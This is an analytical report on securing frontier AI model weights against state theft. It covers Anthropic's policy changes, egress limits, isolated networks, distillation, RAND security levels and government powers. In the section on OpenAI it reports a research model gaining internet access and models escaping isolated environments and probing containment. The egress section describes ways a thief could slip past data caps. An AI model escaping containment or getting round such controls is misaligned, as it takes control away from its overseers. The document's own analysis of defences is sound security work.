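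The slowdown depends heavily on how much work has to be done in isolation. Suppose that 30 percent of researchers' hours involve direct work with the weights, and that isolation doubles the time this work takes. Research then takes 30 percent longer, so a year's work takes nearly sixteen months. If all the work had to be done in isolation, it would take two years.

A developer can save a lot of time by letting researchers run experiments through a restricted interface, without direct access to the weights. Attackers could also use that interface to get in, so it has to be well tested and allow only a few operations, and it won't support some research.

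State-level security would slow some kinds of research more than others. If a file took a day to approve, a three-month training run that needed it would be delayed only slightly. Someone tracking down a bug might need ten small changes, each depending on the result of the last, and could lose ten days waiting for approvals.

It is hard to predict how state-level security will affect the cost and speed of research as AI systems do more of it. An AI agent needs no background check and can work inside a guarded building all night. But if a person must approve every file that crosses the security barrier, a thousand agents will soon create a long backlog of files awaiting approval.

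Faster research also means that the models needing protection arrive sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors in a filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the same filing warns that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. A developer that moves quickly has more to lose from slow security procedures and less time to prepare before it has a model that a state would badly want.

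Karnofsky's account also casts some doubt on the argument that current models don't need the protection. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them or that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments. Version 3.0 relieves that pressure because Anthropic can now admit that a model needs stronger security without having to provide it.

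### Limits on outgoing data

One way to defend model weights, which are large files, is to cap how much data can leave the systems that hold them. This is called egress bandwidth control. Anthropic had a preliminary version in place by May 2025.

Suppose a model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the developer caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 40 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it. The cap would block any attempt to go faster, and the attempt may set off an alarm.

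The cap can be low because most legitimate traffic is small. A model's answer to a question usually takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights take up hundreds of millions of times as much. Researchers sometimes need to move large files, though, and then they must either get an exception or wait. An exception saves time, but a thief may be able to use it to get the weights out. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

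The theft could take less or more than 40 days. A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, accepting a somewhat worse model, needs only ten days at the same rate. Using two separate exits, each with the same cap, would reduce that to five. But if ordinary work already uses 40 of the 50 gigabytes, a thief who wants to stay under the limit can take only 10 gigabytes a day and needs 200 days for the uncompressed file.

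An intelligence service that plans operations over years can easily wait 200 days. It could send the weights out in small pieces disguised as normal traffic. The cap helps against such an attacker only if the developer can also distinguish the weights from normal traffic.

Several other attackers can avoid the cap altogether:

- an insider who can raise the limit, approve an exception or carry a storage device out of the building
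- a supplier or spy who has tampered with the equipment that enforces the limit
- a thief who wants research secrets, since a valuable training method may fit in a short document
- a saboteur who alters the model where it is and has no need to take it away
- a rival who trains a model on the outputs of another, known as distillation, and collects them through ordinary accounts

RAND asks for hardware limits at SL4 because an intruder who has taken over the software may be able to switch off a software limit. Anthropic has described its controls as a step toward isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. The controls have already required Anthropic to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which it would need to know to isolate them.

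### Does protecting weights displace other security work?

Karnofsky also worried that Anthropic had neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of threats. The company's effort to meet the ASL-3 standard focused on a handful of measures, above all limits on outgoing data, which Karnofsky considered a reasonable bet. Karnofsky thought that if ASL-3 was not supposed to stop sophisticated insiders, Anthropic would probably have met it even without these limits.

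This objection is serious because an attacker needs only one weak point. A company that spends a year building an elaborate barrier around its weights may leave an old server or a careless contractor's account unprotected. Attackers who get in that way can steal customer data or research, or tamper with training, without breaching the barrier.

Anthropic soon faced this choice. In May 2026 it postponed part of its trial of extreme security and moved the people and resources to a goal it calls "Leveling up across the board", which is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The company judged that early progress on the list would do more for safety than finishing the trial on time.

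But the two kinds of work overlap a great deal. Anthropic describes the wider program as hardening its systems against attempts to compromise its model weights and training, so much of the "unsexy" work protects the weights too. The limits on outgoing data also improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks in general.

The argument also assumes that the company has a fixed amount of effort to divide. With $131 billion in the bank, Anthropic could pay for both programs. Skilled people who know its systems are much scarcer than money, and new hires cannot replace them in a few weeks. But a company can train more people if it starts early, so the argument is persuasive as advice about what to do this quarter but much less persuasive as a reason to keep putting off the harder work.

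Even a company that fully accepts the objection has no reason to ignore states. An intelligence service will use a careless contractor's account, and may prefer it to an expensive zero-day exploit. General security improvements therefore make its work harder too, but they cannot keep out an attacker with the resources to go on finding new weak points.

### Anthropic's trial of extreme security

The trial began as one of several ideas for "moonshot" research. The February 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier targets, proposes a "Mock Secure Research Environment". Anthropic would simulate its main ways of working under extreme security, at very small scale, to see how productivity changed. The simulation would include isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security.

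In April, Anthropic selected this project and promised a first phase by May 15, consisting of an inventory of the necessary components and a "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines". On May 5, the company moved the deadline to September 30 and said initial discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

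One to two years from May 2026 means between May 2027 and May 2028. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both judgments are right, a model that a state would very much want to steal could exist before the network that might protect it.

By October 19, Anthropic had built its prototype. Most of the effort went into test environments, where it ran typical workloads to measure the loss in productivity. It also examined which systems would take longest to change before it could operate without outside connections. It listed the necessary controls and began to implement them. Anthropic concluded that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, and planned to run some inference systems, which produce a model's answers, in isolated environments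 soon.

The October update does not give the productivity loss, the expected cost or a timetable for full isolation, or say whether Anthropic still has the doubt it expressed in May. Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those are good reasons to keep a list of weak systems private, but it is less clear what a spy would gain from learning whether a typical research task took 20 or 60 percent longer.

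Even a published figure could understate or overstate the loss of research speed. Anthropic did not focus on physical security, so its tests probably missed much of the time that staff would lose to searches at the door, bans on personal phones and work they can do only on site. A small trial also has no long queue of researchers waiting for approval. But the measured loss could be too high because people are slow at first with unfamiliar tools, and a company committed to isolation would redesign those tools.

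The plan for isolated inference suggests that Anthropic found at least part of the idea workable. Inference is easier to isolate than research because the software changes less often and the system mostly needs to receive and return text. Researchers constantly change what they run and want to look inside the model, so Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the figure for their lost time.

### OpenAI's training without internet access

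OpenAI adopted a form of isolation in autumn 2026, for a different reason. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

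The change followed a series of incidents, Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. One of them, in July, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded from it that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI now also monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

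OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet within weeks of an incident and went on training, which weakens the sweeping claim that strong security would slow research too much. The change must have some drawback, because a model learning to use the web now has to practice on stored or simulated pages, but OpenAI evidently accepted it.

Cutting a training system off from the internet also gives some protection against theft, because a thief who has broken in has one fewer way to send the weights out. The continual tests may reveal forgotten connections that a human intruder could use.

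But containing a model is much easier than defending against a state. OpenAI can contain a model while trusting its engineers, suppliers and buildings, whereas a top-tier state attacker would try to compromise all three. A training cluster with no internet access may still accept commands from the company's internal network, and an attacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop can try to reach the cluster that way. The commitment also concerns training. Once a model is finished, the company moves it to systems that serve its staff and then its customers, and an attacker can wait until then to attack.

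The July incident suggests caution even about containment. If a model can escape an isolated environment, a skilled team using a similar model may be able to break into one. In 2024, before models could do original security research, RAND already thought a top-priority state operation was more likely than not to reach into an isolated network.

A developer would have to run a harder test than OpenAI's to learn whether isolation is a workable defense against states. It would give a team of expert attackers a cooperative employee, a tampered server and several months, while its researchers tried to do their normal work in the isolated system. The developer could then measure how much protection the isolation gives and how much it slows the researchers' work.

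## Would a developer that secured itself alone fall behind its rivals?

A leading developer that slowed its research to protect its models might fall behind its rivals, unless they all slowed by the same amount. Anthropic gives this as its reason for recommending strong protection against states to the whole industry without promising to provide it itself. The argument applies even to a company that can afford the protection and knows how to build it.

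### Anthropic's collective-action argument

In its current policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all developers took costly precautions, but a developer that takes them alone may pay the price without making anyone safer. The argument has four steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on all the leading developers, so no single company can make it acceptably low.
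2. If one developer pauses to put safety measures in place, others may go on training and releasing models with weak protections.
3. The developer that paused falls behind, and loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. The developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, but that it looks likely enough to prepare for.

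One company's precautions make little difference to AI risk in general if its rivals don't take them too, but this is less clearly true of theft. A thief looking for any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon will choose the developer with the worst security, so one careful company makes little difference. But a state that wants the world's most capable automated researcher has to steal it from the company that built it, so that company's own security matters most. The argument is therefore weakest for a developer with a clear lead, which is also the developer a state has most reason to attack.

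The second and third steps describe a developer that stops work, and they apply much less to one that continues at nine tenths of its former speed.

The fourth step assumes that a careful developer near the front makes the others more careful. Anthropic's best example of this is its first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote similar frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. Being a serious competitor probably helped Anthropic set this example, but its rivals copied a commitment it had made before they did.

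### Karnofsky's case against slowing down alone

Holden Karnofsky's personal case for version 3.0 goes further than the policy. Karnofsky thinks many people are too hopeful in seeing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the others will cheat. According to Karnofsky, some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it and would feel no pressure to pause themselves. Karnofsky declined to name these companies.

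Karnofsky doubts that a company could raise the alarm by pausing alone. There may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused during such a period would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. It might also lose influence, because a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

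Karnofsky does not rule out a lone pause in some future situation, and objects mainly to promising one in advance. Another of Karnofsky's reasons for dropping the old promise was the pressure it put on Anthropic's risk assessments. According to Mowshowitz's review of the new policy's details, a critic who writes as aysja drew a harsher conclusion from this pressure, arguing that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-regulation has failed.

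Most of Karnofsky's argument is about a pause that everyone could see and that might last for years. Rivals would find it much harder to notice or exploit a modest slowdown inside another company.

OpenAI has accepted some of these smaller burdens. Its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also said that its eleven-day pause in the autumn put it at a competitive disadvantage, as ai-today.org reports in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI took both steps mainly to control its own models, and a few months are too short to show their full effect. But in December its models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so it was clearly still among the leading developers.

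### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still considers delaying a model an option. In Appendix A of the policy, it sets out what it will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
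| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment is stronger than much of the criticism of version 3.0 suggests. Anthropic's recommendations for models of this kind cover theft by top-tier states, and it expects them to require security at roughly RAND's SL4. If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would therefore have to hold back until it could make a similar case about its own model.

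However, Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its competitors may be keeping secret, and it concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. The second commitment also lapses if a single competitor with a highly capable model is careless. Karnofsky expected these commitments, as written, to do little good or harm.

Mowshowitz points out that the table leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker protections. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead in that case, provided it thinks its own measures are sufficiently better. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover, which shows its attitude but is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

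OpenAI has a comparable clause. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
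- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

The clause could loosen some strict rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

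Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in 2025 to explain why it does not demand the most security possible.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk to the world. This was allowed because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

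Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that this was an exception for emergencies and that the new policy differs in kind. Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a threshold unless others commit to holding back. Mowshowitz argues that if a commitment depended on what rivals did, the company should have said so clearly from the start.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff described the old policy as firmer than it turned out to be. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, told a critic online that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the security conditions alone could trigger one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Some told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hacking programs and was ready to pause if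 it could not. No version of the policy explicitly gave such a strong assurance about state attackers.

Hubinger later replied that the comment described where the lines were but did not guarantee that Anthropic would never move them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitment sound more ironclad than made sense. He said this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism.

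Karnofsky can more credibly claim to have been consistent. In 2023 Karnofsky helped the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies. METR proposed an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says the main hope was always for regulation. But a company that used the exception was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

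Habryka accepts the strategic argument but still thinks that Anthropic broke its word. In Habryka's view, the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but people who break promises should be held accountable. Otherwise nobody will believe the next promise, which would make it harder to get several wary companies to act together.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that if all competitors are "transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk, the company will do as well or better. Mowshowitz takes no comfort in hearing that a company will be as responsible as its least responsible major rival, but expects Anthropic to do better in practice. If several developers adopt Kaplan's rule, none has to act first, because each can wait for the others.

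Dropping the commitment may also make regulation harder. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers are much more willing to require practices that some developers already follow than ones that none do. Mowshowitz uses this observation to argue against the new policy. If Karnofsky is right, a company that wants a rule for everyone has a good reason to follow it first.

### When would protection pay for itself?

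Anthropic argues that safety measures threaten a careful developer's competitive position. Theft threatens it too, because a state that steals the leading model can give it to a rival company. A developer that wants to stay ahead has to compare how much of its lead it would lose through safety measures with how much it would lose through theft.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a state-backed rival and a theft would erase the whole lead. If security measures slow its work by 10 percent for a year, it loses 1.2 months. If they reduce the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, say from 50 to 30 percent, they save an average of 20 percent of the six-month lead, which is also 1.2 months. The measures therefore save at least as much time as they take, on average, if they reduce the chance of theft by at least 20 points.

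| Slowdown for one year | Months lost | Cut in the chance of theft needed, with a six-month lead | The same, with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 25% | 3 | 50 points | 100 points |
| 50% | 6 | 100 points | Impossible |

At a 50 percent slowdown, the developer loses its six-month lead even if nothing is stolen. The measures could at best break even, and only if theft was otherwise certain and they prevented it completely. The earlier example of isolation, which doubled the time needed for 30 percent of the work, falls between these cases. The developer would lose about 2.8 months and need to cut the chance of theft by 46 percentage points to break even.

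This calculation somewhat understates the value of security, because a developer slowed by 10 percent has only 4.8 months of lead left to lose. With a 50 percent chance of theft and no extra security, the developer keeps three months of its lead on average. The measures match that average if they cut the chance of theft by 12.5 points, to 37.5 percent. But if the chance of theft was below 20 percent to begin with, measures that slow the developer this much would shrink its average lead even if they prevented all theft.

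The example also leaves out factors that push the answer in different directions. A thief without enough chips or engineers would not erase the whole lead, and if theft erases only half of it, the required cut doubles to 40 points. But a stolen copy without safeguards can do harm regardless of who is ahead, and some security work keeps protecting later models after the year in which it slows research.

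Nobody knows the real probabilities, but RAND's experts estimated that several methods would give top-priority state operations a better than 80 percent chance of success against a company with basic security. It is unclear whether any measures that sacrifice a tenth of a year's progress would lower a top-tier state attacker's chance by 20 points, though a cut of that size seems modest if the chance starts that high.

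### Rivals at home

The most important omission is competition within a country. Suppose a second American company is one month behind the first. If only the first company adopts the measures, it loses 1.2 months and falls slightly behind. It may then lose customers, investors and staff almost immediately, while theft by a foreign state is uncertain and may hardly affect its sales.

The United States as a whole loses less, because its lead over the state-backed rival shrinks only from six months to five. But the country also gains little from the first company's spending on security. The second company has taken first place, and the foreign state can steal its model, which is now slightly better than the first company's and less well protected.

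If both companies adopt the measures, the first stays a month ahead of the second. The country gives up 1.2 months of its lead over the foreign rival, and neither company is an easy target. Whether the added security is worth the lost time depends on the break-even calculation, but in this case the country that loses the time also gets the benefit.

A company's interest can therefore differ from its country's even when its managers are honest and patriotic. Most of the benefit of stopping a foreign spy goes to other people, while the company that slows down to do it bears most of the loss. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will choose to provide enough security.

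### One rule for all developers

If no developer can secure itself alone without falling behind its rivals, the natural remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Anthropic accepts this, and says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and for countries to harmonize their standards.

Others in the industry have reached similar conclusions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that by September OpenAI was publicly calling for a slower race.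 On November 30 the company proposed shared safety standards for AI developers in *People must remain in control of the future*.

These proposals mostly concern how fast AI should advance, which is hard to agree on. The Information reports in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has taken employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed. It expects OpenAI to find any agreement difficult. OpenAI's November proposal does not specify the first threshold at which developers would have to prove their safeguards, or what evidence would be enough.

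A common rule on security should be easier. Inspectors can check whether a company has isolated its network or vetted its staff without deciding how capable a model should be. A government can also apply such a rule to its own companies without a treaty, because its country benefits from stopping theft whatever other countries do. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host and deploy their models, to secure the systems they control.

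Companies that reached an agreement with each other would still need to guard against states. Anthropic recommends that developers base their level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Two developers inside the same regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, but both would still face a threat from a foreign intelligence service outside it.

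A developer can therefore reasonably use the collective-action argument if it does what it can without excessive burden and pushes for a binding rule, but not if it declines to act alone and also opposes a rule for everyone.

### Distillation as a way around weight security

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned about this in a joint advisory in September 2026. They said six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

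*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies collected answers from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the agencies list the models each company targeted. They reached the models through official interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another.

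The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and cuts the cost of training a leading model.

A developer that spent heavily on protecting its weights could still see its lead shrink, because rivals can train their own models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. The developer would then have less of a lead to lose to theft, so protecting the weights would be worth less. If distillation cut a six-month lead to three months, security measures that slow research by 10 percent would have to reduce the chance of theft by 40 percentage points instead of 20 to be worthwhile.

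In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models from distillation, reasoning that they had not reached potentially harmful abilities. The agencies say the Chinese campaigns began at about the same time. Anthropic's reasoning made sense for a policy about catastrophic harm, but harmless models can still help a rival catch up, and the argument against a developer securing itself alone is largely about rivals catching up.

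Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, also make theft less valuable. The best of them are Chinese, and as of December 2026 they are some months behind the leading American models. Moonshot AI, one of the six companies in the agencies' warning, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. A state that steals a leading American model therefore gains an advantage of some months, after which it may be able to download a similar model for free.

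Stolen weights still offer much that distillation does not. A thief gets all of the model's abilities and can run it immediately, while a company that distills it sees only what the developer's filters let through and then has to train its own model on its own chips. A spy can also steal a model before its release, whereas distillation has to wait until outsiders can use it. An unreleased model may be the one a state wants most, especially if the developer is using it to automate research.

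Distillation is also part of the reason Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If American developers stop it, Chinese models may fall further behind, and stealing the weights will become more attractive. A developer that stops distillation should therefore strengthen its protection against theft at the same time.

A short lead could become more valuable. If automated research doubles the pace of AI progress, a three-month lead will represent as much progress as a six-month lead does today, so a state will have more to gain by stealing the leader's model.

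## Can only governments stop the best intelligence services?

A rule requiring every developer to defend against top-tier state attackers would remove the fear of falling behind, but it would achieve little if no company could comply. Developers and their defenders often say that none could, because only a government can stop such attackers. Their main evidence is two sentences in RAND's 2024 report, which support a narrower claim.

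### What RAND said about SL5

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible", a judgment about the technology of mid-2024 that applies to governments as much as to companies. It also wrote that putting all of SL5's measures in place "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so someone still had to develop several of the SL5 measures. But RAND had left out any measure that required novel research or might not be feasible, so the remaining work was hard engineering that did not depend on a scientific breakthrough.

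The biggest gap concerned models in public use. A developer can keep weights on an isolated network, but its customers still need to reach the model. RAND recommended building an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that banks use to guard cryptographic keys. The device uses the keys for a few permitted operations but never releases them. An AI version would hold the weights, take in a question and return only the answer.

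RAND warned that some SL5 measures might take years, but it still advised companies that need to climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures at once. Its report left government action out of scope, so it did not compare what companies and governments could achieve.

### How Anthropic and Karnofsky use the statement

Anthropic quoted both sentences in February 2026, when it stopped promising to meet its higher security levels on its own. It argued that the protections in its old policy might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND to show how hard the task was. But Anthropic also says it had left those higher levels largely undefined, so nobody can tell whether meeting them would have required SL5 or something easier.

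Karnofsky applied the statement more precisely, to the situation SL5 is meant for, in which the best-resourced states make model weights a top target. However, Karnofsky's case for dropping the old commitments concerned state-backed programs in general. Many of these run operations that RAND places at SL4, which its statement doesn't cover. For those programs, the argument depends on Karnofsky's own judgment of how fast the company could work.

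### The gap between SL4 and SL5

In its chapter on security levels, RAND mentions help from the national security community only for SL5. A company can buy or build most of what SL3 requires, such as dedicated machines for the weights, decoy systems that expose intruders, and an elite outside team to test its defenses.

SL4 is much more demanding. The company must audit the code in its hardware, vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity. Its security team must be able to find zero-days and have experience dealing with intelligence agencies. The company must also meet the US government's requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. RAND warns that SL4 sacrifices significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

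Confidential computing, an important SL4 measure, was not ready in 2024. It protects data inside a sealed part of a chip while the chip is working on it, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found that new AI chips were beginning to include it, but that nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and run leading models. RAND's work therefore does not establish whether a company can reach all of SL4 alone.

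The table compares the attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out with the RAND level that best fits each of them.

| Attacker left out | Closest RAND level | Does RAND's statement support leaving it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee acting alone who has access to systems that process weights | SL3 | No |
| Non-state group with state-level resources | SL4 | No |
| State program running a standard operation against the company | SL4 | No |
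| Employee whom a state has recruited | SL4 or SL5, depending on the operation | Only if the operation is a top priority |
| Top-tier state attacker | SL5 | Yes, given the technology of 2024 |

Anthropic currently recommends roughly SL4 but does not commit to meeting that level itself. The supposed impossibility of SL5 can't explain this, so Anthropic needs other reasons, such as cost, time and competition.

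Anthropic recommends SL4 for automated research and means it to cover theft by top-tier states. But SL4 stops only most standard operations, and a top-tier state would probably give top priority to stealing a model that can replace whole research teams. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying the level to the strongest plausible attackers, but SL4 is too low if those attackers are top-tier states.

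### Is SL5 still impossible?

Since 2024, researchers have moved from saying that SL5 is out of reach to designing parts of it. The most important work is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, six months after Anthropic quoted the older report. It describes an SL5 facility for running finished models and concludes that developers could build one today with proven technologies.

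The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Some of the links between them are data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would check the most critical components with mathematical proofs, and keep them small and simple enough to make this practical.

This kind of security requires a facility with few outside connections, fixed software and very few people allowed inside. RAND accepts that these limits rule out many uses, and recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It urges developers and governments to start detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that this can be done has not yet been tested in practice. The design also covers only trained models, and doesn't show how hundreds of researchers could train and modify a model at SL5.

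Other work suggests that the rest will take longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied how to protect research secrets, concluded that some defenses against highly capable states might need government support and years of preparation. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years and will probably require government involvement.

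In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, RAND's Sella Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. A task force described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is drawing up a technical roadmap with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centers and national security. In July, it presented a set of SL5 requirements for data centers at a workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), where RAND presented a standard for SL3.

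The claim "currently not possible" is therefore out of date as a blanket statement. It may still be true of training, research, and serving a model to the general public. A developer that relies on it in late 2026 should say which of these activities it means.

### What governments have that companies lack

A state attacker chooses a target, finds a way in, reaches the developer's model weights, copies them out and then uses them. Governments have four powers that can interfere with these steps, mostly at the beginning and the end.

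| Power | Step of the attack it hinders | Nearest thing a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on planned operations | Preparation, before the attacker touches the company's systems | Buy commercial threat reports and compare notes with rivals |
| Security clearances and counter-intelligence | Recruiting an employee or planting one | Check references and monitor staff at work |
| Authority over suppliers | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Inspect purchases and choose suppliers carefully |
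| Retaliation | The decision to attack, and open use of the stolen model | Sue the thief or publish the evidence |

**Intelligence.** A government agency that spies on a foreign intelligence service may learn which companies that service is targeting and how. In 2023, for example, US agencies warned companies about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that was targeting American infrastructure. Companies cannot lawfully gather this kind of information themselves.

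However, companies do not always get the information they need. Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts who complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One said that the government shares too much technical detail, which companies can often find on their own, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. An agency can give more detail to employees with security clearances, but those employees must read it in a specially secured room and may be unable to share it with the colleagues who run the defenses.

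A top-tier state attacker may try to get a spy hired at a company. A government can make this harder through security clearances, checking applicants against intelligence records and then monitoring criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new warning signs. It can also use counter-intelligence powers to tap a suspected spy's phone and make an arrest.

Many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, though, and a US clearance requires citizenship. Mitch and colleagues suggest a lighter check that doesn't grant a clearance, in which an agency would tell the company only whether a person had passed. This would probably need new legal authority. The agency that handles clearances also has a large backlog already. And checks that look for foreign ties may miss an employee who sells secrets to pay off debts.

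A company can refuse to buy from a supplier it distrusts, but it often cannot tell who made the parts inside a product. A government can inspect factories, demand records and ban a supplier from the whole market. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that Western governments develop a security standard for AI data centers, which they could write into their purchasing and export rules.

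Banning a supplier doesn't provide another source for its parts. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that attributes the lack of replacements to China's control of the industries that make most generators, transformers and other critical components. According to the report, China will probably delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to developing superintelligence.

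A government can retaliate by imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats, charging hackers with crimes or attacking the attacker's own systems. US law generally forbids a company from breaking into someone else's computer, even to delete its own stolen files. Some evidence suggests that threats work for a time. In 2015, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies and the US government threatened sanctions, China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

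The threat of retaliation is probably least effective against the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. A state that makes a theft a top priority has already decided to accept serious consequences. It may also expect to escape punishment, because its victim may not notice the theft or be able to prove who did it.

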